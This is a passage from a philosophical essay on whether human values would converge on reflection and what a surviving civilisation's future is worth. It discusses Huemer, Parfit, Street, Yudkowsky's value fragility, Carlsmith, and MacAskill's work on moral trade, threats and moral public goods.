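In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argued that history provides evidence of such a pull. Huemer is a moral realist, which means he thinks there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants, and that we can know some of them. He also thinks the moral truth is broadly liberal. By "liberal" he means a commitment to treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence.

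Societies have moved towards this outlook on many issues. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote. People once honoured conquerors such as Alexander the Great, but would now be more likely to condemn them as criminals.

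Huemer argues that people who deny objective moral knowledge cannot explain this convergence. The change is too fast for genetic evolution. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, and nobody thinks a gene for racism died out then because racists began having fewer children. Culture can change quickly enough, but this doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction on so many issues. He finds it hard to believe that slavery, torture, dictatorship and the exclusion of women all lost support at around the same time for unrelated reasons.

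Huemer's own explanation is that people can grasp some moral truths through reason, as they grasp truths of mathematics, although emotion and upbringing often mislead them. In every generation, some people are slightly less biased than the rest. They recognise more of the truth, though not all of it, and persuade society to take a small step towards it. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism. Once people had accepted his position, later reformers could more easily extend toleration to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

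If this is right, moral progress has a cause that should keep operating, and societies should converge on moral truth much as they have converged on the age of the Earth.

But the trends Huemer describes are less independent than his argument requires. Campaigns for racial and sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and Britain pressed many other countries to give up slavery. If one change spread through connected societies, there is only one trend to explain. *Moral Teleology*, a book that defends the idea of moral progress, explains it through cultural evolution and rejects the realist explanation.

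Growing wealth could also explain the convergence. In the blog post *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that wealth changes values in predictable ways, and that this fits the evidence much better than the idea that the world is slowly learning moral truth. Huemer had considered whether people might have genes that make them more liberal when they are rich and secure. He replied that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet oppressed everyone else. But wealth can affect a whole society differently from a person within it. Hanson notes that rich societies have much lower fertility than poor ones, even when the rich and poor within a society have about the same number of children. Huemer also argued that humans have not lived in rich societies long enough to evolve a special response to them, but wealth could change people's values without such a response.

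Hanson also doubts that values have converged. They have changed a great deal, but it isn't obvious that people disagree less than they did thousands of years ago.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we would approve of modern values whether or not they were correct, because we grew up with them. Huemer partly answers this by arguing that liberal values oppose the biases we would expect from our genes and cultures, such as favouring our own group. That is some reason to trust them. But the record of moral change looks more mixed on other moral views. A total utilitarian, for example, might regard the fall in family size as an enormous loss. If the US fertility rate had never dropped below four, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of whom would presumably be glad to be alive. And factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals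 a year.

Even if moral progress has been real, its causes may not help with the questions that remain. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing. Chickens can't do any of those things, and neither can people who will never exist unless we create them. Digital minds might be able to complain, but someone could design them to enjoy their servitude.

Huemer's mechanism doesn't depend on victims speaking for themselves, so it might eventually deal with these cases. But it works in small steps over centuries, which might be too slow if people make the most important decisions soon. It has also produced only limited agreement. Huemer observes that nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in his sense. Yet ethicists still disagree about whether it is good to create happy people, how much animals matter and what makes a life go well, so the whole world could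 become liberal without settling these questions.

### Parfit's hope

Philosophers who have spent their lives on moral questions still disagree about them. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was too early to be discouraged. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts, he argued in 1984 that religion had held ethics back, much as it held back science before the scientific revolution, and that people had pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time. He concluded that it was not irrational to hope that ethics would one day converge as the sciences have.

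Parfit later thought that a great deal depended on this. In a passage quoted in Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* (2012), he considers what would follow if we and others would have deeply conflicting moral beliefs even in ideal conditions. We would have to believe that only we could recognise the truth, and Parfit asked, "How could we be so special?" He concluded that anyone who thinks we know moral truths by intuition must defend the claim that such conflicts would disappear. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he was deeply unsettled by disagreement with philosophers he admired.

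In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit tried to show that three rival moral traditions agree more than their supporters realise. Consequentialists, at least of the kind Parfit preferred, judge principles by how well things would go if everyone accepted them. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, and contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, sets out the argument connecting them, which starts from the premise that everyone has strong reasons to want what is best from an impartial point of view, and that other considerations do not decisively outweigh these reasons. On this argument, the principles everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best, and these are probably also the principles nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit concluded that the three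 groups are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

Baumann objects that theories can agree on which acts are right and still disagree about why. A consequentialist thinks keeping a promise is right because of the results, while a Kantian thinks it is right because everyone could will the principle behind it. This may be a serious problem for Parfit's defence of realism, but it matters less for predicting the future, because if two theories agree about every possible act, their followers will build the same world.

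A bigger problem is that Parfit's agreement leaves open the most important question, which is what "best" means. People can all accept the principles that would make things go best, yet some might want a galaxy full of pleasure and others one full of art and knowledge. Critics from all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misrepresented their views, so even the agreement he described may be between theories that few people hold.

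Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal conditions. One possible example comes from the American South, where the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violence helped deter cattle thieves. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argued that the resulting moral difference between North and South might well survive ideal conditions, because neither side seems to be missing any relevant facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a moral realist can reply that people on one or both sides have not reflected enough. Nobody can test this reply properly, because philosophers also disagree about what enough reflection would be.

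Parfit thought that merely possible disagreements were a much weaker challenge to our beliefs than actual ones. Chappell asks why it should matter whether anyone actually holds a view, if it is consistent and we cannot refute it. Parfit's reply, quoted in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), just asserts the difference again.

Chappell seems right about what we are justified in believing. But predictions about the future depend heavily on who exists, because imaginary people don't control resources. This is a reason for optimism if everyone now alive has similar enough starting points. The long-term future, however, may contain many kinds of people who don't exist yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people will enhance their bodies and others will upload their minds to computers and then redesign those minds. Disagreements that are now only hypothetical could then become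 real.

### Better advice

Human beings may be bad at moral philosophy. Bostrom suggested that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do it at all. Superintelligent AI could be much better at moral philosophy, and could also correct factual mistakes and point out errors in people's reasoning. Each person might be able to run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and using different methods.

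Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would help people to reflect, but doubt that it would lead most of them to the same views. People with different starting points might reach different conclusions without making any mistakes. Many people might not ask for open-ended advice either. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and to want advice on how to achieve their goals rather than on whether those goals are wrong. Someone might likewise ask an AI how best to serve their religion, on the condition that it not question the religion.

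Others would ask what they would value after long reflection, then ignore the answer. If you suspected that after thousands of years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Hearing the arguments might not change your mind either, because an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought might not persuade you now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

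A good adviser could break the argument into smaller steps, as Huemer's reformers do. But people would have to want to take each step, and an adviser who worked on them until they wanted to would be closer to manipulating them.

### Pooling evidence

The commenter simon suggested a different route to agreement, which applies to people who want the good de dicto. Such people are probably uncertain about what is best. According to agreement theorems, rational people who start with the same probabilities and know one another's current opinions cannot go on disagreeing. So if everyone pooled their information, they should end up with similar degrees of confidence in each moral theory, and should want similar futures. This wouldn't work for people who want the good de re. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't resolve their disagreement.

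The problem is that the argument requires people to start with the same probabilities. Someone who begins almost certain that only humans matter, and someone who begins almost certain that all sentient beings do, can see the same evidence and still disagree. Moral disagreements often seem to be like this. The argument also assumes that "the good" means the same thing for everyone. If it means "what I would want after reflection", two people can both want the good de dicto and be looking for different things. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since people who share a mistaken starting point may agree on the mistake. So the argument is most useful where people disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence.

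### Abundance

People in a very rich society might use most of their wealth to do good, even if they were no wiser than people today and cared only slightly about doing good. After a certain point, spending more on yourself makes little difference to your life, but spending more on others can continue to do about as much good per dollar, because there are always more people to help.

We can put this in terms of a quasilinear utility function,

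U = f(x) + g(y)

where U measures how well a person satisfies their own preferences, x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on promoting the good. The function f rises more and more slowly, while g rises in a straight line. ("Quasilinear" means that the function is linear in one of the two kinds of spending.)

Suppose that f(x) = ln x and g(y) = y/1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars a person spends on themselves and y is the number they spend on the good. An extra dollar adds 1/x if spent on themselves and one millionth if spent on the good, so they do best to spend on themselves until x reaches $1 million and give away the rest. Someone with $100,000 therefore gives nothing, while someone with the same preferences and $1 billion gives away 99.9 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the people who decide how society goes after AGI could be millions or even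 billions of times richer than people today, so they might give away nearly all of their wealth even if their desire to do good were much weaker than in this example.

The argument's weakness is that desires other than the desire to do good can also be linear. Some people might think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for them as 1,000. Others might want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or have as many shrines to themselves as possible. Some may want larger works of art than their rivals have, in which case they would never have enough.

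Suppose our billionaire also likes collecting galaxies, and that spending z dollars on this adds z/900,000 to U. A dollar spent on galaxies then always adds more to U than a dollar spent on the good. The billionaire will spend $900,000 on ordinary comforts, the rest on galaxies, and nothing on the good, even though the desire for galaxies is only about 11 per cent stronger than the desire to do good. So abundance favours whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied, or the strongest one where several are linear, whether or not that desire is good.

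An ideology could play the same role as the galaxies. For example, someone might spend a fortune on temples to a favoured god and sincerely believe this is altruistic.

The behaviour of today's billionaires is also some evidence against the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at around $16 trillion. If it earns 5 per cent a year, their annual income from it is $800 billion, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent. This could understate their eventual giving, since some may plan to give later. But they already have far more than they need for their own comfort, and most don't behave like the generous billionaire in the first example.

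### If moral realism is true

Whether reflection would lead people to the same moral views may depend on what morality is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think realism has mixed effects on WAM-convergence. It makes people more likely to reach shared, correct beliefs, because there is a truth to find, but less likely to act on them. If moral truth doesn't depend on what we want, it may be very different from what we want, and the correct view might strike most people as weird or even alien.

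What happens then depends on how moral belief affects motivation. *Internalists* think that moral beliefs motivate us by their nature, so if you really believe stealing is wrong, you are at least somewhat averse to it. *Externalists* think that you could believe it and be no less willing to steal. Either way, people could fail to act on the moral truth, as the immortal dictator could. If internalism is true, they could avoid learning it, which may be why many of us don't like lectures about how much we should give to charity. If externalism is true, they could learn it and do nothing, like people who agree they ought to give more but still don't.

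Moorhouse and MacAskill don't establish that the moral truth would be alien. If Huemer is right that we have some ability to detect it, some of our present convictions are probably correct, and the truth can't be completely unfamiliar. But it could be familiar on everyday questions and very strange on others. For example, it might imply that we should replace human life with something that produces more value from the same resources. Most people would probably resist that conclusion even if they had accepted every step in the argument for it.

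Realism would be a more promising route to convergence if beings could experience goodness directly. On a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call meta-ethical hedonism, goodness is a property of some experiences, and we have direct access to it when we have them. Any human, alien or AI that had such an experience would be inclined to believe it was good, so very different beings could come to share the same values. But they would first have to be able and willing to have the experience. If only a completely different kind of mind could have the best experiences, a human might have to stop being human to learn that they were good.

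### Street on starting points

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that realists are entitled to think reflection leads to the truth. Her argument, as Chappell presents it, begins with the variety of consistent moral views. We can imagine aliens who think that pain is good in itself, or an "ideally coherent Caligula" whose values are abhorrent but involve no mistake in reasoning. Our own values came from evolution, psychology and culture. If moral facts have no effect on the physical world, as many realists accept, they did not shape our values, and it would be a striking coincidence if those values were right. Street compares realists who are sure that their values are right to someone who insists, with no evidence, that they have won the New York Lottery.

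Street concludes that moral truth is not independent of us in this way. On her constructivist view, what a person has reason to do is whatever withstands scrutiny from that person's own standpoint. If Caligula reflects perfectly and still wants to torture people, he has not overlooked anything.

Chappell, a realist, replies that the comparison with a lottery fails. In a fair lottery every ticket has the same chance of winning, but we don't have to think that pain is as likely to be good as bad. If helping others is good, then evolution set us roughly on the right track by giving us sympathy for them. This reasoning assumes some of our moral beliefs to defend the rest, which Chappell accepts because nobody can justify anything to a person who doubts everything.

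This is a reasonable defence of our confidence that torture is wrong, but it gives us no reason to expect Caligula to agree. Chappell accepts that people could reason without any error of logic or procedure and still hold radically different moral views. On Chappell's account, we should consider ourselves lucky to have started with a psychology that responds to the right things. A future person or an AI might not start with such a psychology.

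### If moral realism is false

"Accurate" convergence is harder to define if there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, which ties what is good to what people prefer. In its simplest version, one outcome is morally better than another if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences. This clearly won't happen, because people want different things, and each person cares much more about not starving than about strangers not starving.

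On a more sophisticated version, what is good is what you would prefer after idealised reflection, say if you knew all the facts, had corrected your mistakes and could think for as long as you liked. The idealised versions of different people might agree even though the people themselves don't. But something would have to make them agree, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ethics has too many "free parameters", questions that facts and logic leave open.

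Suppose Ana and Ben both become classical utilitarians after reflecting for a very long time. They agree that the best future is the one with the most pleasure, after subtracting pain. They still have to decide which physical systems can feel pleasure, which experiences are the most pleasant and how to produce those experiences most efficiently. Ana decides that the best experience is a deep calm, while Ben prefers a fierce joy that no human has ever felt. Neither has made a mistake about physics or psychology, and both could describe exactly what goes on in each kind of mind.

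If realism is true, one of them may be wrong about which experience is better, but if it is false, there may be nothing left for either to discover. Ana would fill the galaxies with calm, and Ben might think she had wasted almost all of them. Their shared human nature is unlikely to settle the question, because human preferences developed among a tiny range of possible experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that expecting two people to prefer the same experience on that basis is like expecting them to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

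People who are not utilitarians must also decide what else has value, how to trade one good against another, and whether more of a good thing is always proportionately better. Small chances of disagreement on each question add up. If two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, their chance of agreeing on all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Real moral questions are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why agreeing about most things may not be enough.

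People who reflect on their values must decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much simplicity counts in favour of a theory, and how far from their present values they are willing to go. An objectively correct way to reflect would settle these choices, but someone who doubts that there are objective facts about what is good will probably also doubt that such a way exists.

The argument is less damaging if small disagreements lose little value. If Ben thought Ana's calm was 95 per cent as good as his joy, he would lose little by getting calm instead. Free parameters prevent a near-best future only if slightly changing one of them destroys most of the value. That is a separate claim, which could be false even if people never converge.

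### What holds on either view

Intelligence and careful reasoning do not guarantee convergence, whether or not moral realism is true. Street and Chappell disagree about whether Caligula is making a moral mistake, but they agree that he could be perfectly consistent. So we cannot conclude that future people will agree just because they, or their AI advisers, will be cleverer than us.

Motivation can also fail whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people may not care about moral truth. If it is false, they may not care what they would want after a million years of reflection, as with the birthday present. In both cases, WAM-convergence requires people to be willing to let what they learn change them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea confusing, expect reflection to leave their views as they are, or regard their idealised selves as undesirably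 alien.

Many people think that humans would converge with one another after reflection, but not with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that their arguments make this middle position less plausible. If a near-best future is a narrow target, human nature is too vague a guide to lead all of us there. Something outside human nature would have to, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that might lead aliens and AIs there too. The middle position is easier to defend for less demanding kinds of agreement. Humans might all come to oppose torture and want everyone to have enough to eat, while Caligula's descendants might not. But this agreement would secure only a decent future, and a follower of maxipok who relies on convergence needs a near-best one.

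## What survival is worth without convergence

If moral views stay divided, a surviving civilisation will probably spend much of its wealth on something other than what is best. The loss could be small or almost total, depending on how quickly value falls as people's aims move away from the right ones.

### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He imagined an immensely powerful mind that lacked just one of our values. Without boredom, it might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. If it cared how experiences felt but not whether they were real, it might enjoy the feeling of helping a friend without ever helping anyone. If it placed no value on consciousness, it might make real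 discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky claimed that omitting any of several values would be ruinous, but not that every omission would. He did not expect intelligence to supply a missing value. He thought that our taste for novelty, for example, was an accident of human evolution, and that most minds would explore just enough to find a good option and then stick with it. In the stock example of a worthless future, an AI turns everything into paperclips.

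The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility more generally, as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation. The best argument he has found for it is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what you want once people optimise for it. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices, as hedonists and preference theorists do about curing diseases. But a powerful agent searches a much larger range of options and picks the one that scores highest on its own values. If the two sets of values disagree about such extreme options, the agent's choice may be no better by the other set than a random one.

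The premise that value is fragile needs defending. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but AI systems trained to imitate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Whether value is fragile in practice depends on which mistakes are likely, how bad the worst small mistakes would be, and what the agent wants. An agent content with one galaxy, for example, may leave the others to people with different values.

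### Other people's values

Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but the argument from Goodhart's law isn't limited to machines. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asked how many humans would also be "paperclippers" by one another's standards. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with experiences disconnected from reality, both of which Yudkowsky thinks would leave the future worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar upbringings, styles of thought and even blogging communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

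Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead you to distrust everyone else, and then your own future self, whose values might change. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion, because he thinks plenty of people would do far better than paperclips if they ruled the universe. But he argues that someone who fears slightly wrong values in an AI, and not in other people, needs a reason for the difference. Convergence of human values on reflection would be one, but it is a convenient but unproven empirical hypothesis. Without convergence, either value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks or survival under human control is worth much less than he assumes.

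Carlsmith also doubts that we should judge people by what they would do with absolute power. Human societies have never needed everyone to want the same things, partly because laws, incentives and checks stop anyone from remaking the world alone. One reader of the essay added that if powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, and it doesn't seem to be. This is a good reason to think that people with different values can live well together, at least while each has something to offer the others, but it doesn't show that they would produce anything close to the best future.

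### No easy eutopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill examine how much such a society might miss. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90 per cent. The best feasible future is roughly what we would get if things went better than in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. They conclude that only a narrow range of futures are even mostly great.

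This conclusion implies that a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that most of us would consider wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive.

They first point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, often without recognising them as wrongs. Many moral views imply that we are still living through a catastrophe. To opponents of abortion, the world permits more than 70 million killings a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of diseases that would be cheap to prevent, and socialists see extreme inequality. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. These views conflict, but if any of them is right, a society can be deeply flawed while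 most of its members are content. That supports the claim that serious flaws are easy to miss. It gives less support to the claim that a single flaw usually destroys most of a society's value, since many people who hold these views still think the world contains a great deal of good.

Greater wealth and freedom might remove many of today's flaws, so Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what could still be wrong with the common-sense utopia, whose hundred billion inhabitants are happy and free. It might be far too small. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a civilisation that stays in one solar system could achieve less than a billionth of the value that was possible, and its inhabitants would not notice anything missing.

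Digital minds are another danger. People might own them as we own software, leaving them much worse off than they could have been. But if society let them vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. There may be no cautious option that every reasonable moral view would accept.

### Value as a product of factors

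A single flaw can do this much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors rather than a sum. Similarly, someone with good friends, a good job and plenty of money may still have a bad life because of severe depression.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average of each factor is 0.5. With five factors, the average value of the future is

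0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent of the maximum. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. Even the best one in a thousand reach only about 0.48, so if we treat that as the best feasible future, the average one is worth about 6.5 per cent of it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the average future would be worth 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent of the maximum. The model also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about population size. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average would be one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. If value were the average of the factors rather than their product, the average future would be worth 50 per cent. The model shows how a society could do fairly well on everything and still lose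 most of the available value, but we would need other evidence to know whether real futures are like that.

### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, turns the question into one about priorities. As in *Beyond Existential Risk*, they multiply the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the expected value of the future without one:

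EV ≈ S × F

Here S, for "surviving", covers only this century, and F, for "flourishing", is a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill thinks S is more than 80 per cent and F is less than 10 per cent. If S were exactly 80 per cent and F exactly 10 per cent, the expected value of the future would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, and so would raising F to 12.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10.

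F also has much more room for improvement than S. Removing all the risk would add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. This ratio is sensitive to the estimates. It is only 1.9 with S at 65 per cent and F at 50 per cent, but 9,801 with S at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent.

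MacAskill and Trammell add that a world that needs saving will probably not flourish. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19 per cent of the possible value, while the badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and would achieve 1 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average value is 10 per cent. But if you learn that you have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance you live in the badly run world. The future you have saved then has an expected value of only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent.

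Even so, improving F may not be the better use of anyone's time. Nobody can solve either problem completely, and if raising F by one percentage point is more than eight times as hard as raising S by one point, the same effort does more good spent on S. MacAskill and Trammell think their case is most likely to fail here. S may be easier to raise because most people don't want to die, which creates a large hidden demand for safety. By the US government's usual measure of how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans by a tenth of a percentage point is worth over $1 trillion to them. There is hardly any demand for using distant galaxies well. Stockpiling protective equipment also requires no international agreement, whereas rules about space or the rights of digital minds probably do.

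Much also depends on what counts as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a near-total loss only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Ord sets the threshold at about a tenth of potential value. If F is below 10 per cent, the average "surviving" future in this model would therefore be a catastrophe by Ord's standard, and a follower of maxipok who used that standard could agree with much of what MacAskill recommends.

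### How good MacAskill expects the future to be

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of surviving at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. *Convergence and Compromise*, his Forethought paper with Moorhouse, reports that he later raised this to about 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying the arguments in more depth. These figures are judgements, since nobody has a sample of long-term futures from which to estimate the average. A tenfold revision within a few years suggests that the latest figure could also change a lot.

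The figure is higher mainly because people who disagree can still trade. The few who want the best future do not need to persuade the majority to build it if they can acquire enough resources to build it themselves.

### Moral trade

Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other accessible galaxies to the utilitarians. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, whereas a vote might have given the minority almost nothing. This is moral trade, in which people with different moral views each give up something they care about less for something they care about more.

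The trade works because the majority's wants are modest. If both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible, every galaxy one gained would be a loss to the other. They might still gain by building something they both valued, such as a society whose members are blissful and wise. But with two equally powerful groups, even a perfect combination could only double what each would get from using its own share separately. A hundredfold gain would require a single way of life that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

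People with similar views are not necessarily better trading partners. If Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing but worship different gods, they may have little to offer each other. Either might do better to trade with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment.

Moral trade also needs people to keep their promises, which advanced AI might help to enforce. Power must be spread widely enough for someone with the right view to have something to trade. The law must also allow that person's project, and majorities often ban things they see no point in. Trade may also be easier early on, because people who still lack ordinary comforts may trade away their claims to distant galaxies for little. Once they are rich, they may want the galaxies for themselves.

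### Threats

Differences in values make trade possible, but they also make threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice, because if he pays, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, animals may suffer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy much of the future's value, because suffering may weigh more heavily than happiness. Suppose a unit of resources does ten times as much harm when used to carry out threats as good when used well. If people used 95 per cent of resources well and 5 per cent to carry out threats, the good would come to 95 and the harm to 50, for a net value of 45. If they used 10 per cent to carry out threats, the harm would exceed the good.

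If people carry out threats on a meaningful scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is likely only on moral views that cap value, let goods offset bads before applying the cap, and don't give bads much extra weight. If society could prevent threats, trade would work well for most of the other views they consider, but not for those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. They say they have not studied threats in depth, so this part of the argument is especially uncertain.

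### Moral public goods

People may also care a little about the same things while caring much more about their own projects. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as one of flourishing civilisations.

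If they act separately, they all choose copies, and each person gets 1,000, counting a flourishing galaxy as 1. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets 1,000,000, because there are a million flourishing galaxies. The agreement makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards, without anyone becoming less selfish.

The difficulty is free-riding. If everyone else keeps the agreement, a person who breaks it gets 999,999 flourishing galaxies and one galaxy of copies, which total 1,000,999. This is slightly better than cooperating, so everyone is tempted to break the agreement. A contract that takes effect only if all million people sign would remove the temptation, but a single refusal would block it. If 90 per cent were enough, most people would hope to leave the signing to others. Some might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the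 shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour governments that can tax people for goods they vote for, along with a wide distribution of power. In the example, an agreement among fewer than a thousand people would not be worth making.

The scheme also needs the right kind of preferences. Many people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their income to good causes, even when they learn how much good each dollar can do. If people keep behaving like that, a better bargain will not change how much they give. Shared preferences can also be bad. People might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or a billion people might prefer to fund the glory of their nation, and coordination would make these projects easier too.

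### Whether bad futures need bad motives

These arguments mostly concern how much good a surviving civilisation might fail to achieve, but such a civilisation could also do more harm than good. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gave a reason to think this unlikely. People sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Even the worst atrocities have usually been a means to some other goal or a side effect of pursuing one, and sadists may partly want power or status. MacAskill concluded that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst, which gives us some reason to expect the future to be good overall.

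In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept MacAskill's claims about motives but reject the optimism he draws from them. They point out that we learn little about the futures in between by comparing the best and worst ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a future worth 100, a 0.1 per cent chance of one worth −100 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −10, with the rest worth nothing. The best future is 50 times as likely as the worst, but the expected value is 5 − 0.1 − 6 = −1.1. This is compatible with MacAskill's claim, which was only that there is "some reason" for optimism, but the objection shows how weak that reason is.

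They then argue that moderately bad futures are likely because it is easier to do harm than good. A living body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. Anyone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many today. Likewise, people have built weapons that could kill billions, but no device that could do a comparable amount of good.

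The claim that doing harm is easier than doing good is plausible for what one person can do in a day, but less convincing for what societies do over centuries. How often people cause harm matters more than how easily they could. Almost everyone with a car chooses not to drive into crowds, and vaccines have done enormous good, though slowly and with the cooperation of many people.

Persson and Savulescu think people will often cause harm because they favour themselves and those close to them. In their view, people will accept large harms to strangers as a means to, or a side effect of, smaller benefits for their own side, and wishful thinking will keep them from noticing. Factory farming fits this description well, since the people responsible want cheap meat and the suffering is a side effect.

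But selfishness often also has good side effects. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, most people in history pursued wealth for themselves and their families, and humanity became vastly richer because both sides can gain from cooperation. However, chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot refuse a bad deal the way trading partners can. So the danger Persson and Savulescu describe is greatest where the victims have no bargaining power, and that may be true of most beings in the long-term future.

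They add that harms tend to be larger than benefits. The worst torture is more intense than the greatest pleasure, and hope has no extreme form equivalent to terror. MacAskill agrees that this is a reason for pessimism. But other kinds of mind might not share the imbalance. People who feel strong anger when others harm them are also likely to take excessive revenge, so one harm can lead to more.

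Persson and Savulescu also think that loss lasts longer than gain. Sustaining a good life takes food, shelter and constant effort, but killing someone painlessly ends the good in that life for ever, with no further effort. This is true of one life, but a population replaces its members. A civilisation loses its future irreversibly only if it dies out or can never recover, so the argument mainly supports preventing existential catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu doubt that survivors would recover fully, since shortages could start new wars. They suggest that if such a future really lay ahead, painless extinction beforehand would be better. That reverses the usual case for survival, but it depends on the bad period outweighing everything after it, which is hard to believe if a recovered civilisation could last for millions of years.

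Their last reason for pessimism is that hell could come about by mistake but paradise could not. A complicated system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, and the effects of powerful technology are hard to foresee. But by the same reasoning, most accidents should end in ruins rather than in a lasting hell. Keeping vast numbers of beings alive and miserable takes food, energy and organisation. Someone has to maintain that system, presumably because they get something else out of it, as farmers do. A future full of suffering is therefore more likely to come from a profitable industry than from an accident, and MacAskill's point about motives gives no reason to think such an industry unlikely.

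### Partial people and longtermism

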